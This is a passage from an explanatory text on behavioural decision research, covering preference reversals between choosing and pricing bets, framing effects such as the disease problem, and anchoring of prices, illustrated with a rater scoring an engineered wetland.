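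p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

where a is the share of answers that favour the safe bet both times, d the share that favour the long shot both times, and b and c the shares of the two kinds of reversal. In the first experiment a was 0.085 and d was 0.459, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. No probability can satisfy that, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

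The researchers then took the study to the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where gamblers played with chips worth 25 cents. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic report reversals there too, including for bets with a negative expected value. In one pair that Slovic describes, the safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both have an expected value of 9 chips. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but about 88 per cent of them put a higher price on the long shot. The figure was 87 per cent among those who had chosen the safe bet, so a gambler's choice was almost no help in predicting which bet he would price higher.

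The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from the way psychologists ran experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they recognised that the psychologists' findings threatened economic theory by suggesting that "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices". They described their own experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts that would make the effect irrelevant to economics, including that participants might behave oddly because psychologists were in charge. They paid special incentives, controlled for income and the order of the tasks, let people say they were indifferent, tested whether people were bargaining when they named a price, and had economists run the sessions.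 The reversals remained, which surprised them.

Other economists tried even harder to eliminate preference reversals. Slovic recounts that in 1982 Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the stakes and gave the two bets unequal expected values, but still found many reversals. The same year, Robert Reilly put the money on the desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses, which lowered the rate of reversals somewhat. Researchers eventually removed the effect, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

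### Two explanations, one formula

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downwards for everything else, usually by too little. The safe bet needs little adjustment, because its $4 prize is already close to what the bet is worth. With the long shot she has to come down from $16 to about $4, and she stops too early. One participant defended his price for a long shot by pointing out that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter reminded him that his chance of winning was 7 in 36, he admitted that he had not been thinking of the odds. Someone choosing between the bets has no such starting point, because she can compare the two chances directly, and then the two prizes.

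By 1990, Slovic and his colleagues had generalized this into a hypothesis called *scale compatibility*, which holds that an attribute carries more weight in an answer when it comes in the same units as the answer. When people price a gamble, the prize is already in dollars, but they have to convert the probability, which takes effort, introduces error and may reduce the probability's influence. Asking for a price in dollars may also draw people's attention to the prize.

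The scale compatibility hypothesis predicts fewer reversals when the prizes are not money. In an experiment by Slovic, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, some bets paid cash and others paid prizes such as a week's pass to the local cinemas or dinner for two at a good restaurant. Reversals fell from 41 per cent with cash to 24 per cent with the other prizes. The fall supports the hypothesis, but the remaining reversals must have some other cause. A 1989 study by David Schkade and Eric Johnson used software to record how long people looked at each piece of information. People who reversed spent a significantly larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while people who did not reverse showed little difference.

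The other explanation concerns choice. Slovic found in 1975 that when people adjusted two options until they judged them equally good, then chose between them in a later session, they tended to choose the one that was better on the more important attribute. With baseball players, for example, that might be batting average rather than home runs. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic called this the *prominence effect* in their 1988 paper *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. The most important attribute weighs more in a choice than in *matching*, where a person supplies the number that makes two options equally good. Setting a selling price is a kind of matching, because the seller names the sum of money that is worth as much as the bet.

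Their best-known demonstration used two road-safety programmes. Programme X saved more lives than programme Y but cost more for each life saved, and 67 per cent of people chose it. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. The researchers used that value to infer which programme each person should choose. For example, programme X cost $55 million in the original problem, so someone who said it would have to cost $40 million to be as good as programme Y should choose Y. Only 4 per cent of the inferred choices favoured X.

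Tversky and his co-authors suggested that people choosing between options often pick whichever is better on the most important attribute. This is easier than working out how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another, and easier to defend to themselves and others. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that the pattern extends beyond choosing and matching. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when choosing, or when saying how strongly they preferred one option, than when matching or naming a sum of money. Results from rating scales fell in between, so a score such as the rater's 72 would fall somewhere between a choice and a price.

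A formula in which the weights depend on the type of answer can represent both explanations. The 1988 paper develops a family of such models, known as contingent weighting. A simplified version for the two bets, ignoring the losses, is

V_r(bet) = w_r × P + (1 − w_r) × M

Here P is the chance of winning, M is the prize as a fraction of $16, and w_r is the weight a person puts on P when answering in mode r, which is either choosing or pricing. The safe bet has P = 0.97 and M = 0.25. The long shot has P = 0.31 and M = 1. Suppose, for illustration, that w_r is 0.6 for choosing and 0.4 for pricing.

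| | Safe bet | Long shot | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing (w = 0.6) | 0.68 | 0.58 | Safe bet |
| Pricing (w = 0.4) | 0.54 | 0.72 | Long shot |

The order of the two options changes when w is about 0.53, so a reversal occurs only if the weights in choice and pricing fall on opposite sides of that point. Prominence raises w in choice if people regard the chance of winning as the main attribute, and scale compatibility lowers w in pricing. Either effect could produce the reversal on its own, and the rate of reversals is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

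Reversals also occur with environmental goods. Julie Irwin and colleagues asked people to choose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, and to give a cash value for each. They predicted that people would find nobler reasons for choosing clean air but would have a clearer idea of what a computer costs. Forty-one per cent of respondents chose clean air but put a higher price on the computer.

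### Circular choices or wrong prices

The argument that a reversal breaks procedure invariance assumes that the woman's choices are transitive, but they might not be. She might prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $4, and $4 to the safe bet. Each price could then agree with how she would choose between that bet and cash, and the reversal would come from her intransitive choices.

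The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden took this possibility seriously and developed a theory in which people anticipate regret. Someone who takes one bet compares her result with what the other bet would have paid, so a bet's appeal to her depends on which bet she turned down. Her preferences can therefore be circular without any mistake on her part.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found a way to separate the two possibilities. They added a fixed sum of cash and had people choose between it and each bet. They then looked only at people who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot and whose two prices lay on either side of the sum. For the woman who asked $3.80 and $5, a suitable sum would be $4, and her choices would lead to one of four diagnoses:

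| Long shot or $4? | Safe bet or $4? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $4 | Circular choices |
| $4 | $4 | Long shot priced too high |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Safe bet priced too low |
| $4 | Safe bet | Both prices wrong |

In the second row, for instance, she said she would not sell the long shot for less than $5, but she chooses $4 over playing it. Her choices form a consistent order, with the $4 first, the safe bet second and the long shot last, but her price for the long shot does not fit that order.

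The experiment produced the usual rate of reversals, between 40 and 50 per cent. Only 10 per cent of these were circular, and the other 90 per cent violated procedure invariance. Nearly two-thirds of all the reversals came solely from overpricing the long shot. Scale compatibility predicts this overpricing because the long shot has the large prize. Regret may still explain the few circular reversals, but it cannot explain most reversals.

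The same researchers also found reversals without gambles. They offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74 per cent took the earlier payment. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each, 75 per cent put a higher price on the later one, and more than half reversed their preference. The main source was again that people overpriced the option with the larger amount.

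### Whether people understand the pricing task

Most experiments with real stakes obtain selling prices with a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. The seller states the lowest price she would accept for a bet, and the experimenter draws a counteroffer at random. If the counteroffer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for that amount. Otherwise, she plays the bet. Collins and James (2015) describe this procedure and a straight choice as the usual pair of methods in research on reversals.

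She should do best by asking exactly what the bet is worth to her. Suppose that is $4. If she asks $5 and the draw is $4.50, she keeps a bet worth $4 when she could have had $4.50. If she asks $3 and the draw is $3.50, she sells the bet for less than it is worth to her. Asking $4 avoids both mistakes.

In the 1980s Charles Holt, and separately Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, argued that people with transitive preferences can still show reversals under this kind of procedure. The argument that people do best to state their true price depends on independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. It holds that a person who prefers one option to another still does so when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Someone who violates independence may do best to state a price that differs from what the bet is worth to her. She could then show a reversal even though she had violated only independence,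 which is less central to the theory than transitivity.

This objection does not apply to the delayed payments, which involved no chances, or to the first experiment of 1971, in which students named a price and nobody drew a counteroffer. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded that violations of independence could not adequately explain the reversals.

A simpler worry is that people do not understand the procedure. In 2014 Plott and Timothy Cason reported an experiment in which they gave people a card redeemable for $2 and asked for a selling price under the Becker procedure. The card was worth $2 to anyone who held it, so there was no preference to construct or discover. Most people still named a different price. Many answers made sense if people believed they would receive whatever price they named, as in an ordinary sale, and were trying to get a little more than $2. Cason and Plott concluded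 that a mistake about the rules can look like an unusual preference.

Their argument applies directly to reversals. A seller who mistakenly believes she will receive her asking price has little room to raise it on the safe bet, since nobody would pay more than $4 for a chance of winning $4, but she can ask for up to $16 on the long shot. Her misunderstanding would therefore inflate the long shot's price far more than the safe bet's, and Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman did find that people overpriced long shots.

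Misunderstanding of the rules probably does not explain every reversal. Participants in Lichtenstein and Slovic's third group received individual explanations of the procedure and up to twelve practice trials, and still reversed. Buyers who expected to pay the price they named would lower it, yet buyers reversed too. Sellers who misunderstood the rules should also inflate their prices when the prize is dinner for two, and it is hard to see why they would inflate them so much less than when the prize is cash. But none of these experiments measured how many participants had misunderstood, so misunderstanding could account for a substantial part of the 40 to 50 per cent.

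Randomness in people's choices may also contribute to reversals. The 1971 test ruled out only errors that were equally likely whichever bet a person truly preferred. The casino results are consistent with a different explanation, that most gamblers valued the long shot more and chose almost at random. But the students' choices in the second experiment followed a clear pattern. They chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, and 34 per cent when it carried the smaller. Collins and James attribute reversals to both the type of answer and randomness in choice.

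### Whether either answer reports a preference

If the woman had one ordering of the two bets before anyone asked, her choice and her prices cannot both reflect it, though one of them might. The experiment with the added cash sum gives some reason to favour choice, because people's choices between bets and cash were seldom circular and so could reflect a single ordering. Prices cannot be tested this way, since any set of numbers has an order whether or not that order reflects a preference.

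The prominence effect makes it harder to trust choice as a measure of preference. Participants in Slovic's 1975 study matched options to be equally attractive, yet tended to choose the one that was better on the more important attribute. Either their choices gave that attribute too much weight or their matches gave it too little. Consistent choices are not necessarily correct, because someone who always overweights the chance of winning will also choose consistently.

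Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 men from the third experiment and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once the experimenter had explained the money pump. Someone who corrects himself at once may be recognising a mistake, which suggests that he already had a preference, or he may be forming a consistent answer for the first time under pressure from the experimenter. Two men refused to change anything and maintained that their answers reflected their true feelings about the bets. Another participant said that his valuation of the long shot had changed because he was no longer comparing it with something else.

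These experiments also used pairs that make reversals likely. If one bet had both the higher chance and the larger prize, it would score higher in the formula at any weight, and choices and prices should agree. The ordering becomes uncertain when each option is better in some respect and the person has no fixed rate for trading one advantage against the other. The rater comparing the two wetlands faces the same kind of conflict, between cleaner water and the risk that an untried animal gets into the river.

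## Framing: the same outcome described in two ways

Framing experiments change how the options are described and keep the question the same, unlike the preference-reversal experiments, which changed the question about the same bets. They therefore test description invariance. A *frame* is one of several descriptions of the same facts. For example, "85 per cent of patients survive" and "15 per cent of patients die" are two frames.

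### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. They had to choose between a programme with a sure result and one that was a gamble, with the results stated as lives saved. A second group of 155 people read the same story, but with the results stated as deaths. FORRT's *Framing Effect*, a teaching text on the experiment, gives the second group's answers.

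| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Chose sure option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% | 28% |
| "Die" | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will | 22% | 78% |

The sure option is the same in both versions, because if 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die. The gamble is also the same. The results therefore violate description invariance, but they don't test procedure invariance, because both groups answered by choosing. Each person read only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 50 in every 100 people would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

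Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from some starting point, and each further life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. Suppose, for example, that saving x lives has a value of √x and losing x lives has a value of −√x. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so people take the sure option. Losing 400 for certain is worth −20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so people gamble. People count from 600 deaths when they read "saved" and from none when they read "die", and the theory gives no reason to call either starting point correct.

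### How large the effect is now

In 1998 Anton Kühberger combined 230 results from 136 framing studies and found a reliable effect of moderate size. More recent runs of the disease problem give a smaller effect than the original. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (2020), Wall, Crookes and colleagues ran it four times with participants recruited online, who wrote down their thoughts before choosing. They used 720 expected deaths to make the proportions harder to work out. In the third and fourth studies the disease was Ebola, the patients were children, and a photograph showed either a child recovering in hospital or a child's coffin. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025), McKenzie, Sher and colleagues had each person read both versions in turn. They report only the answers of the 53 per cent who passed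 a comprehension question.

| Run | Sure option, "saved" | Sure option, "die" | Gap in points | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 72% | 22% | 50 | 1.2 |
| Wall and colleagues, study 1 | 71% | 55% | 16 | 0.4 |
| Wall and colleagues, study 2 | 71% | 43% | 29 | 0.7 |
| Wall and colleagues, study 3 | 74% | 44% | 30 | 0.7 |
| Wall and colleagues, study 4 | 70% | 44% | 26 | 0.6 |
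| McKenzie and colleagues | 71% | 55% | 16 | 0.4 |

The last column converts each pair of shares to d, a difference in standard deviations, by multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π. The share taking the sure option in the "saved" version has barely changed in forty years. The effect shrank because the share taking it in the "die" version rose from 22 per cent in the original to between 43 and 55 per cent in the later runs. In two of the later runs most people took the sure option in both versions, so the wording changed the size of that majority but not which option was more popular. The later runs differ from the original in too many ways to tell why the share in the "die" version rose.

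The direction of the framing effect has replicated more consistently than its size. *The Influence of Individualism-Collectivism on Risk Preference and Framing Effects* compares answers to the disease problem across countries and again finds more risk-taking when the outcomes are described as losses.

Psychologists distinguish such risky choices from *attribute framing*, in which people judge one thing that has a single feature described positively or negatively. People rate a treatment more highly when told that 85 per cent of patients survive than when told that 15 per cent die. McKenzie and colleagues describe higher ratings under the positive wording as the standard finding. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) call the framing effect "highly robust", and their example, a 90 per cent chance of winning against a 10 per cent chance of losing, is also attribute framing.

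The framing effect in risky choices depends more on the details of the problem. The original problem states both halves of the gamble but only one half of the sure option. Kühberger found in 1995 that the effect disappeared when he completed the sure option, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Wall and colleagues note that the effect diminishes when experimenters instead leave out half of the gamble, so that people read about the one-third chance of saving everyone but not the two-thirds chance of saving no one. Both changes make the two descriptions equally complete. The effect also changes when experimenters state the results as percentages of lives saved instead of numbers, or make the relevant outcomes improbable.

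### Which arguments come to mind first

The psychologists Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed *query theory* in 2007 to explain how people arrive at an answer to a question. They suppose that people search their memory by asking themselves a series of questions, one at a time. Someone facing the disease problem might first look for reasons to take the sure option and then for reasons to gamble. Finding the first set of reasons makes it harder to find the second, so she ends up with more arguments for the option she considers first and is more likely to choose it. Some feature of the task determines which option she considers first. When Elke Weber and colleagues studied choices between earlier and later payments in 2007, people began with reasons for the earlier payment if it was the status quo.

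The disease problem has no status quo. Wall and colleagues suggest that people start with whichever option sounds better. In the "saved" version, the sure option mentions only people being saved, while the gamble includes a chance that nobody will be saved. In the "die" version, the sure option mentions only deaths, while the gamble includes a chance that nobody will die.

Their first study tested this by having people type out their thoughts one by one, choose a programme, and then sort each thought into an advantage or disadvantage of either programme. The researchers measured the order of the arguments with the formula

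order score = 2 × (R_g − R_s) / n

where R_s is the median position of the arguments for the sure option, R_g the median position of those for the gamble, and n the number of arguments. If someone lists two arguments for the sure option and then two for the gamble, the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1. The reverse order gives −1. The average was 0.40 in the "saved" version and 0.14 in the "die" version, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third study, with Ebola and the photographs, the averages were 0.45 and 0.01, which is a clear difference.

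These results are compatible with query theory, but they don't show that the order causes the choice. Someone who leans towards the sure option as soon as she reads the problem may list reasons for it first. The second study therefore set the order. It had 534 participants, excluding those who failed an attention check. Half had to list arguments for the sure option and then arguments for the gamble, and the other half did the opposite.

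When the order of the arguments matched the one that the wording tends to produce, the odds of choosing the sure option were about 5.8 times as high in the "saved" version as in the "die" version. When the order ran against the wording, they were about twice as high. Both figures fit if the word "saved" multiplies the odds by about 3.4 and listing arguments for the sure option first multiplies them by about 1.7, since 3.4 × 1.7 is about 5.8 and 3.4 / 1.7 is 2. So the order of the arguments changed people's choices, but the wording changed them more. The fourth study gave nearly the same result.

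*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 papers on risky choices, choices over time and choices between options with several features. Changing the order in which people considered the options reduced the framing effect by more than half, from d = 0.92 to d = 0.39. Order may account for less of framing than this suggests, because some of the reduction probably comes from imposing an order that counteracts the effect of the wording, as in the study by Wall and colleagues. But people may not fully follow an instruction to think in an unnatural order, in which case the experiments understate the influence of order. Composto and colleagues conclude that the order and content of people's thoughts explain part of the effect of framing on choice.

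Query theory can also explain why a word affects some people and not others. In *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber offered people pairs of products, one of which included a fee for its carbon emissions in the price. Some people read that the fee was a tax, and others read that the same fee was an offset. The label changed the order of Republicans' arguments but not that of Democrats, because "tax" brought different things to mind for each group. A rater who has strong views about genetic engineering but none about wetlands may likewise respond to "engineered" and hardly notice "living".

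### What a choice of words gives away

These explanations assume that the two frames are equivalent, which makes people's different responses puzzling. Sher and McKenzie (2006) question that assumption in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*. Two statements are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are *information equivalent* only if a listener would learn the same thing from either one. Speakers do not pick their words at random, so a listener can often learn something from which frame the speaker chose.

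McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson showed this in 2003 with a cup filled to the halfway line. People were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had previously been full, so someone who hears "half empty" has some reason to think the cup used to hold more. Speakers can also reveal their opinions through the description they choose. A 1989 experiment had found that people gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie gave other people background on either an impressive team or an unimpressive one and asked them to describe its record to a manager. Those describing the impressive team were more likely to mention its successes, so a manager who hears about successes can reasonably infer that the speaker thinks well of the team.

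The same reasoning applies to food. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that "75% lean" suggests that ground beef is typically less lean than this, and "25% fat" that it is typically less fatty. When a rewording shifts raters' harm scores, or crediting a text to a person or to an AI changes its ratings, the raters may have been drawing similar inferences.

Information leakage is a good explanation of attribute framing because researchers have found that speakers choose the positive wording when they think the thing described is good, and that listeners rate that thing more highly when they hear the positive wording. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established these two regularities for the disease problem. The word "saved" applies to both programmes, so even if it revealed that the speaker was optimistic, it is not clear why that should favour the sure option.

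David Mandel offered an explanation in 2014 that fits the disease problem better. He argued that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", which makes the sure option better than the gamble, since the gamble saves 200 on average. They likewise read "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die", which makes the gamble better, since it averages 400 deaths. On these readings the two versions offer different options, so someone who chooses differently in each is responding sensibly.

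Kühberger's completed sure option supports Mandel, because adding "and 400 people will not be saved" rules out the "at least" reading, and the framing effect went away. But the addition also puts bad news into a description that had contained only good news, and the effect might have gone away for that reason, as Wall and colleagues' account of emotional tone would also predict. McKenzie and colleagues doubt Mandel's reading because risky choices about money show framing effects too, and hardly anyone would take a sure gain of $500 to mean at least $500. Mandel's explanation could therefore account for much, perhaps all, of the framing effect in the disease problem but not for the effect in money gambles.

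### When there is no usual description

Sher and McKenzie's argument also gives a way to decide when a frame is misleading. A doctor who says that 85 per cent of patients survive suggests that the treatment does better than usual. If the standard treatment saves 95 per cent, she has misled her patient without saying anything false, and a patient who rates the treatment highly as a result has a distorted view of it. This judgement requires a known standard for comparison, which exists for medical treatments and for meat sold in shops.

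The engineered wetland has no obvious reference point. One page might describe the plan as "restoring" the quarry, and another as "replacing" the quarry's pond. Both descriptions could be true of the same plan, but they are not logically equivalent, whereas "200 saved" and "400 die" are on the usual reading. "Restoring" invites the rater to compare the wetland with the land before anyone dug there, and "replacing" invites her to compare it with what is there now. She could also compare it with the ordinary wetland that the town might have instead. An ecologist could tell her what each of these is like, but not which one she should use as the reference point.

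Some distortions would still be easy to identify. If "restored" made the rater think the filter feeder had lived in the area before, one sentence would correct her. The difficulty starts when she has all the available facts and still gives a higher score under one word than under the other.

Some philosophers take changes in judgement caused by framing as a sign that the judgement is unreliable. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made this argument, and McDonald, Graves and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) later described it in a paper that combined studies of framing in moral judgements. The argument is persuasive wherever a judgement is supposed to track something independent of it, because two conflicting answers to one question cannot both be right. McKenzie and colleagues reply, about choices in general, that a choice can be mistaken only if the person's own values rank the options, and that often they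 do not.

Their example is someone who gives one feature between two and three times the weight of another, but has no more exact view. Suppose the features are clean water and safety from escaped animals. A plan that scores 5 on both beats one that scores 4 on water and 6 on safety, at any weight in her range. Against a plan that scores 4 on water and 7.5 on safety, the first plan wins by 20 to 19.5 if water counts three times as much, and loses by 15 to 15.5 if water counts twice as much. If "restored" draws her attention to the water and "replaced" to the untried animal, she may choose a different plan under each word, and neither choice conflicts with her values.

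Perhaps the rater should decide for herself whether the wording ought to matter. Kahneman and Tversky eventually took this view of their own experiments, and Kahneman claimed that people who show framing effects wish they did not. The evidence for his claim is mixed. Deborah Frisch reported in 1993 that between 47 and 69 per cent of people who answered the two versions of the disease problem differently thought they should have treated them alike. In an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, 45 per cent of participants rated the same ground beef differently when it was described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat". Only 15 per cent of all participants changed a rating when they saw the two descriptions side by side. On average, those who had rated the beef differently thought it slightly reasonable to do so, and hearing the arguments for and against description invariance hardly changed their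 minds. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the results may depend on how they worded the arguments.

A developer could still show the rater both pages about the wetland and ask for one score. That would stop her from giving two answers, but it would not show that either of her earlier answers was wrong. If query theory is right, the page she reads first may also influence her score.

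## Numbers as answers: anchors, rating scales and insensitivity to size

Even a rater who has read every description of the engineered wetland still has to produce a number. To choose between that wetland and the ordinary one, she only needs to know which she prefers. To score it from 0 to 100, she has to convert a feeling into points, and feelings do not come with a scale. A simple formula shows what she has to supply:

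score = a + b × v

Here v is how strongly she feels for or against the wetland, compared with whatever else she has in mind. The zero of her scale, a, is the score she gives to something that leaves her indifferent. Her unit, b, is how many points she adds for each step of feeling. If v is 2.2, a is 50 and b is 10, she gives 72. Another rater who feels the same but starts from 30 and adds 5 points a step will give 41.

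Both raters would put any list of designs in the same order, because a and b cannot change the order as long as b is positive. But a developer who pools their scores can get the order wrong. Suppose both have a v of 2.2 for the engineered wetland and 1 for the ordinary one. If he scores the engineered wetland at 41 and she scores the ordinary one at 60, the ordinary wetland comes out 19 points ahead, although both prefer the engineered one.

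Most research on how people turn feelings into numbers has used prices instead of points. People handle money every day, so if they have a settled way of doing this, it should show up in the prices they give.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

An *anchor* is a number that someone considers before answering and that pulls the answer towards it. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked for an estimate. People who had seen higher numbers gave higher estimates, though they could see that the wheel was random.

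In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) used the same method with prices. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine and a box of Belgian chocolates. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. They knew they might have to buy a product based on one of their answers. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students would pay more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better wine than for the lesser one.

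Students may not know how much they would enjoy a keyboard they have never used, so the researchers turned to something people could experience in full before pricing it. They played 132 people a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. They then asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked another whether they would do so for 50 cents, and asked a third neither question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, pricing each length three times over nine rounds. The average price was 60 cents in the 50-cent group, 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 44 cents in the group without an anchor. The gap between the groups had not closed by the end of the nine rounds.

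All the groups charged more for longer sounds, with averages rising from 28 to 49 to 66 cents. Ariely and colleagues call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*. An arbitrary number influences a person's first valuation, and her later valuations are orderly relative to the first. They propose that a person has a range of acceptable prices for a bottle of wine, say from $5 to $30, and that almost anything can decide where in the range her first answer falls. Once she has said that an ordinary bottle is worth $25 to her, she has to name a higher price for a rare one.

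Another experiment shows the two stages separately. Ninety students heard the same kind of sound for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. The anchor was the first three digits of their social security numbers, read as dollars and cents. Half priced the shortest sound first and half the longest.

| Order | First price | Second price | Third price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest sound first | 100 seconds: $3.78 | 300 seconds: $5.56 | 600 seconds: $7.15 |
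| Longest sound first | 600 seconds: $5.16 | 300 seconds: $3.65 | 100 seconds: $2.01 |

In their first answers, students charged only 37 per cent more to hear a sound six times as long. Each group then adjusted from its own first price, charging more for longer sounds and less for shorter ones. As a result, students charged $5.56 for the 300-second sound if they had just priced a shorter one, and $3.65 if they had just priced a longer one.

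In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the first anchor people considered affected their prices more than the latest one. If people had treated the anchors as hints about what the sounds were worth, the order should not have mattered by the end. The experiment gave 44 students three different sounds, each with its own anchor question. The anchors rose from 10 cents to 50 and then 90 for half the students, and fell from 90 to 10 for the other half. On the third sound, the students whose anchors had fallen asked for 63 cents, even though they had just considered 10, while those whose anchors had risen asked for 45 cents.

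The anchors changed how much money people demanded to hear the sound, but not how much they disliked it. At the end of the experiment with 90 students, each student ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by seconds or buying spoiled milk. Students with high social security numbers had demanded more money, but they did not rank the sound as more annoying. In the formula, the anchor changed a or b but not v.

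Anchors still affected prices when students bid against one another. In groups of six to eight, 53 students bid to be paid for hearing the sound. Half the groups began with an anchor of 10 cents and half with $1. Within each group the bids drew closer together over the nine rounds, but the bids of the low-anchor and high-anchor groups stayed apart. Raters could likewise agree closely because they all saw the same example score in their instructions, so close agreement alone would not show a developer that their scores mean something.

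An initial question may even influence whether people offer to pay for an experience or ask to be paid for it. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up to these experiments, disputes the idea that people can always tell whether a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant. In one study, some students considered whether they would pay $10 to hear a professor read poetry, and others considered whether they would listen if he paid them $10. The first group then offered to pay for readings of various lengths, while the second asked to be paid, and both groups named larger amounts for longer readings.

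The rater's scale has the same gap. The page doesn't specify whether 50 means "no better than leaving the quarry alone" or "half as good as it could be". On the second reading, 0 means worthless, and she has no score left for a plan that would do harm. She will probably keep whichever reading she adopts for the first plan. Her later scores will then look consistent, and a developer who checks only for consistency will conclude that she had a settled scale all along.

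### Weaker effects in later experiments

Later researchers found much smaller effects of anchors on prices. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the experiment on products with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, using random numbers from 0 to 99 as anchors. In one version 79 students named selling prices, and in another 78 named buying prices. For three products that appear in both studies, the table shows the average price from people with the highest fifth of anchors divided by the average from people with the lowest fifth. A ratio of 1 means the anchor made no difference.

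| Product | Ariely and colleagues, buying | Fudenberg and colleagues, selling | Fudenberg and colleagues, buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Chocolates | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Design book | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Selling prices rose significantly with the anchor for only one of the six products, and buying prices did so for none. The researchers found no anchoring when people priced simple gambles. They caution that they ran their experiments in a laboratory instead of a classroom and used somewhat different products, which may account for part of the gap between their results and the original ones. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment on unpleasant sounds in 2014 and also found a considerably weaker effect than the original.

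Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of anchors and prices. The average correlation between the anchor and the price was 0.27, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the six products in the original experiment. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference. The correlation was 0.21 when people knew that the anchor was random and 0.42 when it seemed relevant to the product, such as a price that somebody else had paid. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in prices that goes with the anchor, about 4 per cent for random anchors and 18 per cent for those that seem relevant.

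*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a newer meta-analysis, finds a larger effect across judgements of every kind, including estimates of facts. The average difference between people who saw high anchors and people who saw low ones is 0.83 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 if the two groups are of equal size. The effect stays large after a correction for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones. Anchors therefore influence judgements in general more strongly and reliably than they influence prices for everyday goods.

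There is good evidence that the first number someone gives shifts towards any number that looks relevant, and that she sets her later numbers relative to the first. The stronger claim, that an ordinary person has hardly any idea what a keyboard is worth to her, has not held up well. Raters rarely see random digits and are much more likely to see a slider that starts at 50, a worked example with a score of 80, or another rater's answer, all of which seem relevant to the question. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that experience with a good may make people's valuations of it more stable. If they are right, the rater lacks this source of stability, because nobody has any experience of a wetland like this one.

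### Agreement on outrage, disagreement on dollars

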